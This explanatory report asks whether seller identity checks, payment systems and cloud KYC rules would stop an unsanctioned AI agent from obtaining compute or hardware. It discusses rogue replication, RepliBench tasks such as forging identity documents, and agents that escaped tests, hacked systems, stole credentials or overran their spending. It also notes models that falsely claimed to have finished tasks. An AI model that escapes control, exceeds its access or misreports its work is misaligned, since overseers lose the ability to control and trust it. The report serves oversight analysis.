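# Do human-staffed ordering and fabrication steps really check an autonomous AI acquiring hardware?

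## Why would an AI have to get past a human seller?

An AI system is software that runs on machines other people built, own and power. Most AI systems answer one request at a time. An *autonomous AI agent* carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. It can search the web, write and run code, send messages and, if someone has given it the means, spend money. An *unsanctioned agent* is an AI agent that acts outside what its developer or operator has allowed.

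To keep running after its operators tried to switch it off, an unsanctioned AI agent would need computers they do not control. To do much in the physical world, it would need circuit boards, machine parts or laboratory materials such as synthetic DNA. Software can design these things but cannot manufacture them, so the agent would have to buy, rent or steal them, or persuade someone to supply them. Buying or renting would mean dealing with a company, such as a cloud provider that rents out computers, a laboratory that makes DNA to order, a *contract manufacturer* that makes goods to other companies' designs, or a print-on-demand service that turns an uploaded file into an object. Each of these companies can ask who is buying and why, but how effective such checks are is disputed.

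The problem can arise even if the agent isn't malicious. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses work by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, traces the motive to training, because developers reward models for solving the problem in front of them by whatever means they can find, and more computing power helps with a great many goals. RepliBench, which tests whether an AI could copy itself and keep the copies running, counts obtaining resources as one of four parts of that ability, according to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026). The other parts are obtaining the model's own files, running them on a new machine, and staying there.

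An AI could steal hardware instead of buying it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses the phrase "unauthorized resource acquisition" for a 2026 incident in which an Anthropic model treated real computer systems as part of a security exercise. A seller's questions don't prevent theft, so even a perfect check on sales would block only some of the ways an AI could get hardware.

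### Dependence as a brake

Some people think that needing human suppliers slows an AI down a great deal. The supply chain for advanced computing gives this view some support. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several stages with very few firms. One Dutch company, ASML, dominates the most advanced chip-printing machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC is central to making the chips, and a handful of companies run global cloud platforms. Firms at these stages can decline to serve particular customers. Such a stage is a *chokepoint*, a step that nearly every route to a product passes through, so a check there reaches most buyers.

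However, a chokepoint in making chips is not necessarily a chokepoint in using them. An agent that wants to run a copy of itself doesn't need to order from TSMC, because it can rent existing machines from a company several steps down the supply chain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI's heavy dependence on physical infrastructure would fall towards the level of ordinary software if capable systems came to need fewer resources. An agent could then place a smaller order, which more sellers could fill.

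Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, argued that an AI would depend on people in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025. His team tried to describe how an AI could use each of nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change to cause human extinction. They concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI had four things: the objective itself, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on once no people were left to support it. But an agent could rent a rack of servers even if it fell far short of being able to cause extinction.

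In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debated when AI systems could sustain themselves and grow if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% even within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty. He thinks AI will keep depending on people because today's humanoid robots have poor hands and short working lives, and because the people who run chip plants know things that no textbook contains. He adds that some work has to be done in particular places. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that the robot can't. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to fill such gaps, while Lee thought the number was closer to tens of millions.

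Even if Lee is right about the tens of millions of people, it does not follow that any of them would slow or stop an AI. Miners, technicians and couriers already work for customers they have never heard of. Lee imagines a society in which an AI directs people through cameras and earpieces, and hopes people would not put up with it, but they can only refuse an arrangement they know about. Cotra similarly argues in a January 2026 essay that AI systems could move towards self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into providing what they need, perhaps in secret, and might hold power while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

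### Suppliers who do not know whom they serve

The other camp starts from that ignorance. Its best-known early statement is a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a founder of the field of AI safety. He wanted to show that an AI with only an internet connection could gain a foothold in the physical world. In his illustration, a vastly superhuman AI designs biological molecules, commercial laboratories make and mail the DNA, and at least one person does the lab work without understanding what it is for. The AI then builds its own means of production and no longer needs suppliers. He guessed that the physical steps might take about a week.

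Yudkowsky offered this scenario as one imagined route among many. It assumes an intelligence far beyond any person's and a form of nanotechnology that nobody has built. The part about suppliers requires only a laboratory that fills an order without learning who placed it, and a helper who asks no questions. Evidence from ordinary commerce can bear on those two assumptions, whatever one thinks of the nanotechnology. The scenario also assumes that the AI gets the design right in very few trials. An AI that had to learn by experiment, as human laboratories do, would have to order repeatedly, and each order would give a seller another chance to notice something suspicious.

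Later writers stopped assuming that the AI would be a superhuman genius. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumed AI systems with no bodies and roughly human abilities, which could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He argued that they could still come to outnumber people and command more resources. Remote workers order from suppliers every day without meeting anyone who works there.

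METR assesses this worry under the term *rogue replication*, which means that AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and can evade attempts to shut them down. It treats rogue replication and AI that greatly speeds up AI research as the two developments that would come before a serious risk of AI takeover. In its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged it very unlikely that systems developed over the following six months, to April 2026, would reach that point.

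Sellers' checks are part of METR's reasoning. METR measures an agent by its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. The model's was about 2 hours 40 minutes. A deliberately aggressive projection gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought even 20 hours was too little for rogue replication. It added that agents do worse in messy real settings than on tests, and that an agent trying to avoid detection by police or fraud prevention teams would need to be much more reliable over much more complex operations. METR therefore counts the people who look for false customers as a real obstacle, though it did not measure how large an obstacle they are. Its low estimate rests mainly on the agents' weakness, so it will stop holding as agents improve, and it covered only the period up to April 2026.

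METR's next assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was less reassuring. METR looked at agents in use inside four AI companies and concluded that they could plausibly start small deployments without permission but could not make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that the systems of the day could not cause a loss of human control. Axios says the abilities that would have to get much better include hiding actions and gaining access to real-world systems, and a seller's check is relevant to both.

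Both camps accept that an AI needs people for now. They disagree about whether those people would find out what they were working for, which depends on what happens when an order arrives.

### An ordinary order

When a small engineering firm orders fifty circuit boards from a manufacturer it has never used, the order usually passes through the same steps, though practice differs between trades and companies.

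It begins with an account. Someone at the firm fills in a web form, and software opens the account. If the buyer is an *automated buyer*, meaning software that places an order itself, with or without a person's authority, the form looks the same to the manufacturer. (How well today's agents manage such forms is a question for measurement.)

The seller may then run a *know-your-customer (KYC) check* to find out who the customer is and whether it may lawfully be served. Banks run thorough checks because the law requires them to. A seller of circuit boards may ask only for a name, an address and a working payment card. In a fuller check, software typically compares documents and names with official records and lists of banned parties, and a staff member looks at the cases it flags.

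The next step is payment, which software at the bank or card company also usually approves or declines within seconds. Many sellers treat a successful payment as evidence of identity because they reason that the bank has already checked the account holder. They are then relying on a check that another company made, possibly years earlier and for another purpose.

A person is most likely to look closely at an order when the seller reviews it. Software tests whether the design can be made, and an engineer may go through it and write back with questions, usually about whether the board will work. An *end-use check* instead examines what the goods are for and who will end up with them. A company can be very good at engineering review and make no end-use checks. DNA suppliers can also use *sequence screening*, which compares an ordered DNA sequence with known dangerous ones. They may add *customer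 screening*, which verifies that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

During fabrication, people on site load machines, inspect the product and correct faults. They see all or part of the goods but often know the customer only as an order number. Renting computing power and storage over the internet, known as *infrastructure as a service*, involves no such step. Software assigns the machine, and the customer can use it within minutes of paying. An unsanctioned agent would need computing power before any other resource, and people built the hardware that provides it long before the agent became a customer.

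Goods then have to reach an address where someone receives them, and customs officers may inspect parcels that cross a border. Rented computing avoids these steps too. Every transaction still leaves a record: account details, payment, design files, messages, delivery address, and, for a cloud company, logs of when each machine ran.

### The customer of record

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot sign a contract in its own right, own a company or hold a bank account, so the customer of record is always a human or an organisation. An unsanctioned agent therefore has to act in the name of its operator, a person who has agreed to help, a company, an invented person, or a real person who does not know about it.

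An agent cannot avoid the identity checks that sellers and banks have built to stop human fraud. But if it uses its operator's real account to buy something the operator never authorised, a know-your-customer (KYC) check can correctly verify the customer without showing who decided to buy.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a remedy called Know Your Agent. A company dealing with an agent would establish which legal person stands behind it, what it can do, what it is authorized to spend, what evidence ties each action to an instruction, and who can stop or reverse the action. Ordinary KYC leaves out the question about authority. The scheme depends on the agent presenting itself as an agent, which an unsanctioned one has good reason not to do.

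### What a check can do

People tend to judge a check by its most visible effect, which is stopping the sale. But a buyer refused by one company can try another, so the value of a refusal depends heavily on *coverage*, the share of suppliers in a market that carry out the check.

A check can also deter buyers. A person who knows that a seller will ask for documents, and that lying on them is a crime, may never place the order for fear of prison or disgrace. Nobody can threaten software with either, although an agent that valued staying hidden might avoid a seller who asks questions. A human helping the AI is easier to deter, provided the helper knows the risks.

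A seller who records a customer's name and fills the order hasn't stopped the purchase, but the record gives investigators somewhere to start if they later find an unexplained machine or parcel. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* treats each acquisition by an agent as a security event that operators can observe, and Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI is taking steps towards self-sufficiency. Purchases are among the more visible steps it could take, if anybody reads the records. Discovering a false customer after the sale is more useful to a cloud company, which can switch the machines off, than to a manufacturer, which cannot take back boards it has already shipped.

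Lastly, a check can delay an order. A request for one more document may hold it for days, and an engineer's query may hold it for a week. Commercial buyers hate these delays, and sellers compete to eliminate them. Against an unsanctioned agent, though, a delay could help a good deal, because the operators may be searching for the agent at the same time. How much it helps depends on the scenario. Yudkowsky imagined an AI for which a week was a very long time, and which would use the wait to look for another path. A week's delay would be a greater setback for an agent of the kind METR assessed in early 2026, which could start a small deployment but not defend it for long.

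## Can AI agents already place and pay for orders?

AI agents can place and pay for orders if their owners let them. By late 2026, card networks, technology firms and cryptocurrency companies offered ways for agents to pay. An unsanctioned agent might try to use the same systems, and its chances of success depend on how each system links a payment to a person.

### Paying with the owner's permission

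Suppose the manager of a small firm wants an agent to buy printer paper for less than $40. The details vary between card networks, but generally the manager first registers a card with the company that runs the agent. The bank that issued the card confirms that the manager is the one registering it, for example by sending a code to their phone. The network then issues a *token*, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and only within agreed limits. The agent finds the paper and gives the token to the seller. The seller passes it to the network, which looks up the real card and forwards the charge to the bank for approval.

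The agent never sees the card number and doesn't have to prove its own identity to the bank. The bank relies on the identity check it did when the manager opened the account. If the agent misbehaves, the manager can cancel the token and keep the card. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Visa and Mastercard are competing to set the rules for both the payments and how people authorise agents to make them.

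A seller may still wonder whether the manager wanted the purchase. Google and a group of payment companies addressed this with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard. Under AP2, the owner uses a cryptographic key to sign a *mandate*, a digital record of what the agent may buy, perhaps with a maximum price and a deadline. Changing the price limit later invalidates the signature. An owner who is present at checkout can also sign for the exact basket. In a dispute, the bank and the seller can compare the purchase with what the owner signed.

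Agents can use cryptocurrency to pay without a card or a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents for each request. The agent asks a website for some data, and the site replies with a price. The agent's wallet, a program that holds its cryptographic keys, signs a payment in a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. The agent repeats its request with the payment attached, and the site verifies the payment and sends the data. The agent doesn't need an account with the site.

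### Who answers for the payment?

The person behind a card payment is the cardholder. It can be harder to say who is behind a cryptocurrency payment, because a wallet requires only a pair of keys, which software can generate without anyone's help. Marino and Juels argue that this removes a control governments have long relied on, a bank's ability to freeze an account or stop a transfer to a customer it considers dangerous. Nobody can easily do either on a *blockchain*, the shared ledger on which many independent computers record cryptocurrency payments.

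Governments still have some control over cryptocurrency through the companies that handle it. They often require exchanges that convert it into normal money to make KYC checks, and they can put similar duties on companies that hold customers' keys. Marino and Juels warn that enforcement is uneven and that some users avoid these checks. But anyone can read the amounts and addresses on a public blockchain, so investigators may be able to follow a payment even when they can't name the payer.

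Operators of AI agents with wallets usually set spending limits and a list of approved actions, according to Wu (2026) in *Where AI meets blockchain*. If a company deploys an agent, existing rules can make that company responsible for the agent's payments. Wu thinks these rules work much less well when an anonymous developer deploys an agent on machines in several countries. Mistakes are also harder to fix than with a card, because nobody can reverse a blockchain payment once it is sent.

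Several groups want agents to carry identifiers so that sellers can tell which agent is buying and who is responsible for it. One proposal is the Know Your Agent scheme. Another is ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that would set up public registries where agents list their identities. Card networks also register the agents that use their tokens.

These identifiers constrain only the agents that use them. An agent that wants to avoid recognition can omit its identifier and order through the ordinary web page, as a person would. The seller learns almost nothing from a missing identifier, because human customers don't have one either. Sellers therefore can't easily enforce identifiers the way police enforce number plates, by stopping cars without them.

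Sellers could refuse every automated buyer that lacks an identifier, but they would first have to recognise them, and many seem far from able to do so. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail's Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026) reports that under a quarter of merchants can clearly identify demand from agents. Sellers could instead make every customer prove that they are human, but honest customers would resent this, and sellers competing for them have little reason to try it.

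The payment systems restrain an unsanctioned agent only when it spends through its operator's own token or wallet. An agent using a token with a $40 limit can spend only $40 with it, even on purchases the operator didn't approve.

### How many agents are buying?

AI agents probably don't place and pay for many orders yet, at least in consumer shopping. In September 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people were using AI to shop but were not yet letting agents control the payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't*, 2026). Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, takes a similar view and thinks consumers will gain confidence through use (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026). Their accounts are more believable because both companies sell payment services for agents and would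 presumably prefer to report rapid growth.

These systems are spreading quickly. By late October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Card and cryptocurrency payments are also becoming less separate. In September Mastercard launched a payment option for agents with Alchemy, which builds blockchain software, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026).

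Figures on AI agents' use of cryptocurrency are poor. Marino and Juels cite a 2024 estimate that as many as a million agents were already using blockchains, but Wu says the data needed to assess this activity barely exists.

None of these figures covers computing power, the purchase that matters most to an unsanctioned agent. Programmers have let software rent machines since long before anyone built a checkout for AI. A cloud customer creates a secret key and gives it to a program, which can then start and stop machines by itself. The charges go on the customer's bill, so the agent makes no separate payment.

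### The DN42 bill

In May 2026 an AI agent used such a key to run up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. It was trying to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the systems that connect the internet's networks. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the hobbyists' side.

On May 9 an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registrations. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user had asked it to join the network and index it. It asked for an administrator to do the registration, because its instructions barred it from writing code there. It also said it had to finish by the following week, when the key its user had provided for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire.

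The volunteers pointed the agent to the registration guide, and when it replied that it didn't have permission to follow the guide, they told it to ask its owner. In the network's chat channel, one member worried about what an "index" would involve. Another wrote that the talk of deadlines "rings my scam bell", though he couldn't see what a scammer would gain.

Amazon's computers were much easier to get. The agent started five powerful AWS machines while its operator wasn't supervising it, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Causes $6,531 AWS Bill by Attempting Unauthorized Network Scan*. Once DN42 members had worked out what the agent was doing, they fed it misleading information to make it waste resources. The operator shut it down after about 24 hours of spending roughly $270 an hour.

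Neither source mentions Amazon checking the agent. The key came from the operator's Amazon account, so any identity check would have been on the operator, when they opened the account. That check may have worked, since Amazon knew whom to bill, but it didn't slow the agent down. A firm spending limit on the account would have helped far more.

The agent was careless with money, but it wasn't a runaway, since its user had asked it to join the network and had given it the key. The hobbyists also caused part of the bill by trying to waste its resources. The case is still useful because an agent with worse aims could have started those machines in the same way.

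The hobbyists stalled the agent for a while by reading its request and asking about it, but they controlled only a hobby network. The company renting out the machines had automated its review of requests, as its customers want.

### When the agent has no account

The DN42 agent depended on its operator's account, and the operator could switch the agent off. To keep running after its operator tried to switch it off, an agent would need an account that the operator doesn't control. The best-known test of whether an agent could get one is *RepliBench*, which the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published in 2025.

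The institute divided the work of spreading across the internet into 20 families of tasks, containing 86 individual tasks by one count in its announcement and 65 by another. In one family, the model must sign up for an AWS account, including confirmation by email and text message. In another, it must pass a simple KYC check by fabricating evidence of identity. The institute ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could, so the models mostly dealt with imitations of banks and cloud companies.

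The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks and measured how often each model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best model did so more than half the time in 15 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, renting suitably sized machines and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

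Every model failed the KYC test. Many of the identity documents they produced were crude drawings. The institute concluded that agents would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without a person's help.

That finding is now out of date. The institute expected scores on the KYC test to improve substantially because better image generators came out after it ran the tests. Some of the failures also had little to do with ability. Some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, others skipped steps that seemed unethical, and a few claimed to have finished work they had never started.

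A pass would have been hard to interpret too, because the simulated check was simple, while a bank may compare a document with official records or ask a member of staff to look at it. Some agents have invented identities when talking to people, but producing a convincing document is a different skill. The institute argued that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't spread by itself, but it did not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed in the real world.

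Other parts of the problem have become much easier for AI since then. In a test by the nonprofit Palisade Research, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude models at copying an AI system onto machines they had broken into rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year (Сизов, 2026, *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, the Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article). Copying a system onto new machines had been difficult for the models in RepliBench. Palisade's test didn't involve opening an account under a false name, though.

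### Is paying for computers now the main obstacle?

Сизов argues that the biggest obstacle to AI's development is paying for computation. As agents get better at the technical work, payment becomes the obstacle. An agent that can copy itself still needs somewhere to run, and renting a server takes money. Moving money usually takes a bank account or something like it, and banks run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep anonymous customers out.

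Some people think the cost of renting chips is a bigger problem for an agent than the identity check. The most capable models are very large. One with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. That is more than a single AI chip usually holds, so the model has to run on several. If the agent needs eight chips and each rents for $3 an hour, it has to pay $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year, just to keep the model running.

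An agent in hiding would also compete with ordinary businesses for the same chips. Large companies get discounts and keep their machines busy by serving thousands of customers, while the agent would get no discounts and would lose its machines, and the money it paid for them, each time somebody found it. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but worse at earning money and staying hidden.

The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that writers on AI safety underrate cost as a constraint. Someone has to pay for every dangerous agent, so such agents will appear only when they can cover their costs. The post estimates that pairs of agents, one doing the work and the other verifying it, could plausibly start covering their costs from late 2027. This rough estimate extends the trend in METR's time horizons and assumes that one property of today's models won't change. Even on this sceptical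 view, cost provides protection for only about another year.

An agent might be able to cover this cost by doing paid skilled remote work. The $210,000 a year in the example above is about what a company might spend on one experienced programmer, and the same eight chips can run many conversations at once.

There is some evidence that people will give money to an AI. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet that began promoting a joke currency called $GOAT after learning of it. Its holding rose to more than $1 million. But buyers knew they were backing an AI's coin, and the agent was a public curiosity, which brought it publicity that an agent in hiding couldn't use.

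For small amounts of work, paying a developer for access to a model is far cheaper for an agent than running its own copy. This gives agents a financial reason to use companies that can read their requests and close their accounts.

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, METR's analysis of rogue replication found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale. METR also considered how agents could earn money through fraud and get computers without any legal standing, the summary reports. This is compatible with the economic objection, since the cost of computing would limit how many agents could run and how soon, even if it didn't stop them from multiplying. An agent that needed only one copy might not be limited very much.

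### Taking access instead of buying it

All of this assumes that the agent pays. In late 2026 an AI agent spent two weeks trying to steal credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models, from the AI search company Perplexity. It failed there but took secrets from two other companies, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*. Сизов says that people were directing the agent and that the attack aimed to run advanced models at Perplexity's expense. If so, those people chose to steal computing power rather than pay for it, and an unsanctioned agent could make the same choice.

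Agents have also gained access to systems without being told to. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a test onto the open internet in July 2026, and that roughly 700 of them took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a much smaller case, an Australian asked an AI assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant resorted to hacking. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The agents did not have to prove their identity to a seller in either case.

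Stolen credentials get around a KYC check the same way the DN42 agent's key did. The cloud company sees a valid account belonging to a customer it has already identified. Its records are accurate but lead to the victim. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher quoted by Сизов, thinks an agent could hide its activity among the victim's normal traffic.

Stolen computing power is less dependable than rented, however. The victim pays for it and may notice a strange bill within days, as the DN42 operator did. The cloud company can then cancel the stolen credentials and shut down every machine started with them. The more computing an agent takes, the larger the bill and the sooner somebody is likely to investigate. Theft by an agent running a large model is therefore easy to notice, so the cost of computing gives victims some protection even when the agent isn't paying. Catching the theft takes a person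 or program that monitors how customers use their accounts, which is a different job from checking their identity when they sign up.

That protection may be weakest inside AI companies. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more plausible there than on the open internet. The companies already have huge numbers of chips and systems set up to run these models. An extra job on a cluster that is always busy might not stand out, and Gray fears that nobody would notice until it was too late. An agent there wouldn't have to deal with a seller. A seller's identity check is a serious obstacle mainly to an agent that has to sign up as a new customer because it has lost its operator's account and hasn't stolen another.

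## Do cloud companies know who rents their computers?

American cloud companies often know little more about a new customer than an email address and a way to pay. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on what they collect before opening an account. Commenters described no standard set of information, but said companies normally require those two things. The department summarised the comments in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that would have made cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US law did not require cloud companies to verify anybody before renting out advanced AI chips.

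### What the seller learns

How much a cloud company finds out about a customer depends mostly on the size of the order. A customer can usually rent one small server from a large provider without dealing with an employee, but has to request thousands of AI chips in advance because the chips are scarce. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, and that cloud companies may already run something like a know-your-customer (KYC) check on these customers to make sure they get paid.

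Many smaller firms also rent out servers, and their practices vary. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that four large companies dominate the American market but had trouble estimating the number of small ones. This also makes it hard to know what a typical small firm checks.

Some customers rent from a *reseller*, a company that buys computing power from a cloud provider and rents it out. Only the reseller deals with the person using the machine, and the bureau warned that foreign resellers might not record who that person is. If American police serve a legal order on the cloud provider, they may get only the reseller's name.

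Decentralised markets match owners of spare machines with people who want to use them, often for payment in cryptocurrency. The owner may see only a wallet address and a job to run. Whether anybody knows the renter's name depends on the market's operator.

Cloud companies learn more after sign-up, because billing requires them to record which chips a customer used and for how many hours. They generally can't see what the customer did with the chips, because their contracts promise confidentiality. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. A cloud company may therefore know that a customer has run eight chips day and night for a month without knowing whether the chips were running a shop's chatbot or an unsanctioned agent.

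### Criminals who rent

Human criminals have taken advantage of this for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes foreign hackers who rent American servers to steal data or spy, then quickly move to other rented servers. By the time investigators trace a server, the hackers may have left it and destroyed the evidence.

Funnull shows how large the problem can get when a middleman is involved. The US Treasury sanctioned the Philippines-based company in May 2025. According to the Treasury, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment sites. The Treasury linked it to hundreds of thousands of websites and more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims, an average of over $150,000 each.

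An identity check on Funnull would have found a real company. To discover the swindlers, the cloud companies would have had to run an end-use check, asking what Funnull was doing with the addresses and who its own customers were.

People also resell access to AI models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, while others used illicitly resold access. When access is resold this way, the company running the model probably knows only the account holder, who may be a reseller or a theft victim.

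People directed the activity in both cases, but the original supplier would find it just as hard to identify an unsanctioned agent that bought from a middleman.

### The 2024 proposal

The US government tried to close some of these gaps. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 extended the plan to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report the training of large AI models. In January 2024, the department published a proposed rule covering both orders.

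Its main requirement was a *customer identification programme*, a written plan for collecting customers' details, verifying the identities of foreign customers and keeping records. It covered nearly everything a cloud company rents out, including free trials, and applied to orders of any size.

Suppose a weather-forecasting company in Chile wants to rent a few servers from an American cloud provider. Camila owns 70% of the company, her brother Diego owns 20% and their aunt owns the rest. The provider would first have to establish that the customer was foreign. It would then collect the company's name, main address, country of registration, means of payment, email address and phone number, and the places where it would use the servers. It would also log the internet addresses from which the company managed its account.

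The provider would also have to identify the company's *beneficial owners*, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. That would include Camila, but Diego and the aunt only if they had substantial control. The provider wouldn't need anyone's national identity number, because the Bureau of Industry and Security thought verifying those would be too burdensome.

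The provider would then verify these details using documents, other sources or both. It would need to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The bureau estimated that identifying and verifying a customer and recording the result would take an employee 20 minutes on average.

If the provider couldn't verify Camila, it would follow its own written plan. It might refuse the account, or let the company use the servers under restrictions while it kept trying to verify her. Restricted access is convenient for honest customers, but it could let an unsanctioned agent start running before anyone had finished checking it. Either way, the provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

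If the forecasters rented from a reseller in Santiago instead, the American provider would have to make sure that the reseller ran the same kind of programme. The provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem with its checks.

If the forecasters trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would also have to report the training to the Commerce Department, along with the customer's contact and payment details. The department planned to publish technical conditions for which models counted, and these might include the computing power used in training. The duty would also apply to a transaction that "could result" in such training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would still have this duty if it deliberately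 avoided the facts, because the department's definition of knowledge included wilful blindness.

### Would the rule have identified an AI agent?

The rule had no minimum order, so it would have applied to an agent renting a single server. But a provider would have had to take reasonable care in checking a customer's claim to be American, and once it was satisfied, the rest of the rule would no longer have applied, so an agent using an American operator's account would have faced little extra scrutiny.

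The rule also assumed that a person controls every customer. It defined a beneficial owner as an individual, meaning a natural person. If software was making a company's decisions, the provider would still have recorded the humans who owned the company or appeared to run it, even if they didn't know what it was doing.

### What the providers said against it

Many commenters in 2021 accepted the rule's aim but worried about its cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. It assumed about 25 providers for its low estimate and 1,837 for its high estimate, which included every American telecommunications reseller in case all of them also rented out computers.

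To keep costs down, the bureau let each provider design a programme that suited its business. Resellers could adopt their supplier's programme, and companies that were already good at preventing abuse could apply for an exemption. The bureau refused to exempt small firms as a group, because malicious customers could then use them. It also admitted that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits, so nobody could show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

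The rule would have let the Commerce Department restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in a whole country, if they were using American cloud services for cyberattacks. Some commenters warned that the threat of this would push customers towards foreign providers. The bureau replied that it would consider the harm to American companies before using the power. That might reassure the companies, but it doesn't help much against an agent, which could switch to a foreign provider as easily as any other customer. The rule also didn't cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

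The checks also raised privacy concerns, particularly about whether they would comply with European data protection law. The bureau thought they would. It proposed that providers protect the records and show them only to employees who needed them. Providers would still hold more personal information than before, which might attract thieves.

The reports on AI training raised a different difficulty, because cloud companies can't easily see what their customers are training. In April 2024 the i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on what customers certify about their models. This is reasonable for an established AI company that would face penalties for lying, but nearly useless against an unsanctioned agent, because the agent would write the certification itself.

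The bureau's aims included stopping hackers at sign-up and giving police useful records when they investigated an attack. A few commenters thought the effort was futile because skilled hackers would get past the identity checks. Evidence from other trades is needed to judge how often false customers do so. But even a customer who gives a false name may leave a record of a real payment or internet address.

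### What became of it

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since then.

The rule has lost part of its legal basis. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026). The duties on foreign resellers and the reports on AI training came from that order. The basic identity checks came from Trump's own 2021 order, which Biden still cited days before he left office, in the White House's *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to Deal with the National Emergency* (2025). The department could therefore probably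 still finish that part of the rule.

American policy has since concentrated on keeping China from using powerful chips, including chips that a Chinese company only rents. Export law didn't use to cover rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country.

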